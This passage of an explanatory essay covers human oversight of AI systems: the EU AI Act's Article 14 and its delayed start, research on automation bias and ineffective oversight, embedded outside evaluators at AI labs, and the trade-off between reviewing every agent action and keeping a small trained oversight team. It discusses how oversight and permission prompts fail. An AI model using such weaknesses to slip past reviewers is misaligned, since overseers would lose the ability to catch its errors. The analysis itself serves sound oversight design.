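The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the part of the EU's AI Act that requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override the system, stop it safely, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

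The article therefore deals with monitoring and responding but contains little about learning. It covers listed uses, such as deciding on welfare benefits, and certain regulated products, so it would not usually apply to a coding agent inside an AI company.

It has also not taken effect for these systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

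Companies will need those standards, because the law does not say how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Without a definition, a company could formally meet the duty by providing a trained employee and a stop button, and never find out whether that employee notices errors.

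Ben Green, who studies technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, so the policies give "a false sense of security" and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators had handled.

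Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and get democratic approval before using the algorithm. This would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones. But the demand for evidence is practical, and the evidence can favour human oversight. DeepMind's raters would pass such a test on the doubtful sentences, while people answering permission prompts would probably fail it.

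AI companies have meanwhile begun to give outside evaluators internal access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

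Embedded evaluators could help most with anticipating and learning. They have fewer reasons than employees to accept a convenient explanation, and they can ask for records that a company did not think to offer, as METR's July investigators did. Because they stay at the company, they can also learn what normal work looks like before an incident. These arrangements are too new to have a track record. The evaluators' influence comes mainly from what they publish, and they depend on the companies for access. An early sign of success would therefore be a published finding that led a company to change something it had wanted to keep.

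### Everyone in every decision, or a practised few?

A company that adopts any of these proposals still has to decide how to use its staff's time. It can involve a person in every decision, or maintain a smaller group that practises, has spare time and can stop work on its own authority.

For large numbers of routine decisions, the evidence favours the smaller group. People at permission prompts added half a percentage point to what the AI reviewer caught, and DeepMind's raters improved on the AI only when they focused on the sentences it flagged as doubtful. A small group can also have several members judge a hard case independently. In DeepMind's first round, majority votes were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single raters.

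The evidence for the group's other advantages is weaker. Waymo's overloaded remote team and the July investigators' unread results show what happens when people run out of spare time, but not how much they need. The case for authority also rests on failures, such as Robodebt, where people kept finding the fault for years but could not stop the scheme. None of the experiments compared a team that had the power to halt work with one that did not.

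A small group has its own serious weakness, because it sees only the cases sent to it. The tests on safety tasks suggest that an AI's confidence is a poor way to choose those cases, and the group would never see one where the AI was confidently wrong about an unfamiliar hazard. The group therefore has to spend part of its time checking random samples and following leads it chooses itself, and developers need a quick way to tell it about anything odd. Even then, the group will not know each project as well as the person who runs it.

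Some decisions should always involve a person. If an action is rare, hard to undo and can wait an hour, and the reviewer knows something the AI does not, the burden of a careful check is small compared with the harm from a mistake. Changing a hospital's live database is one example. If an organisation requires the same sign-off for thousands of harmless commands a day, reviewers will probably give less attention to the one that matters.

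Nobody yet knows how the two arrangements compare on unforeseen hazards. A company could find out by giving two groups the same total hours, spreading one group's hours across every approval and concentrating the other's in a trained team, then exposing both to the same unfamiliar faults in a sandbox. It should measure how many faults each group stops and how long that takes. It should repeat the test after a year, when the people who no longer approve every command have had time to forget what the agents usually do.
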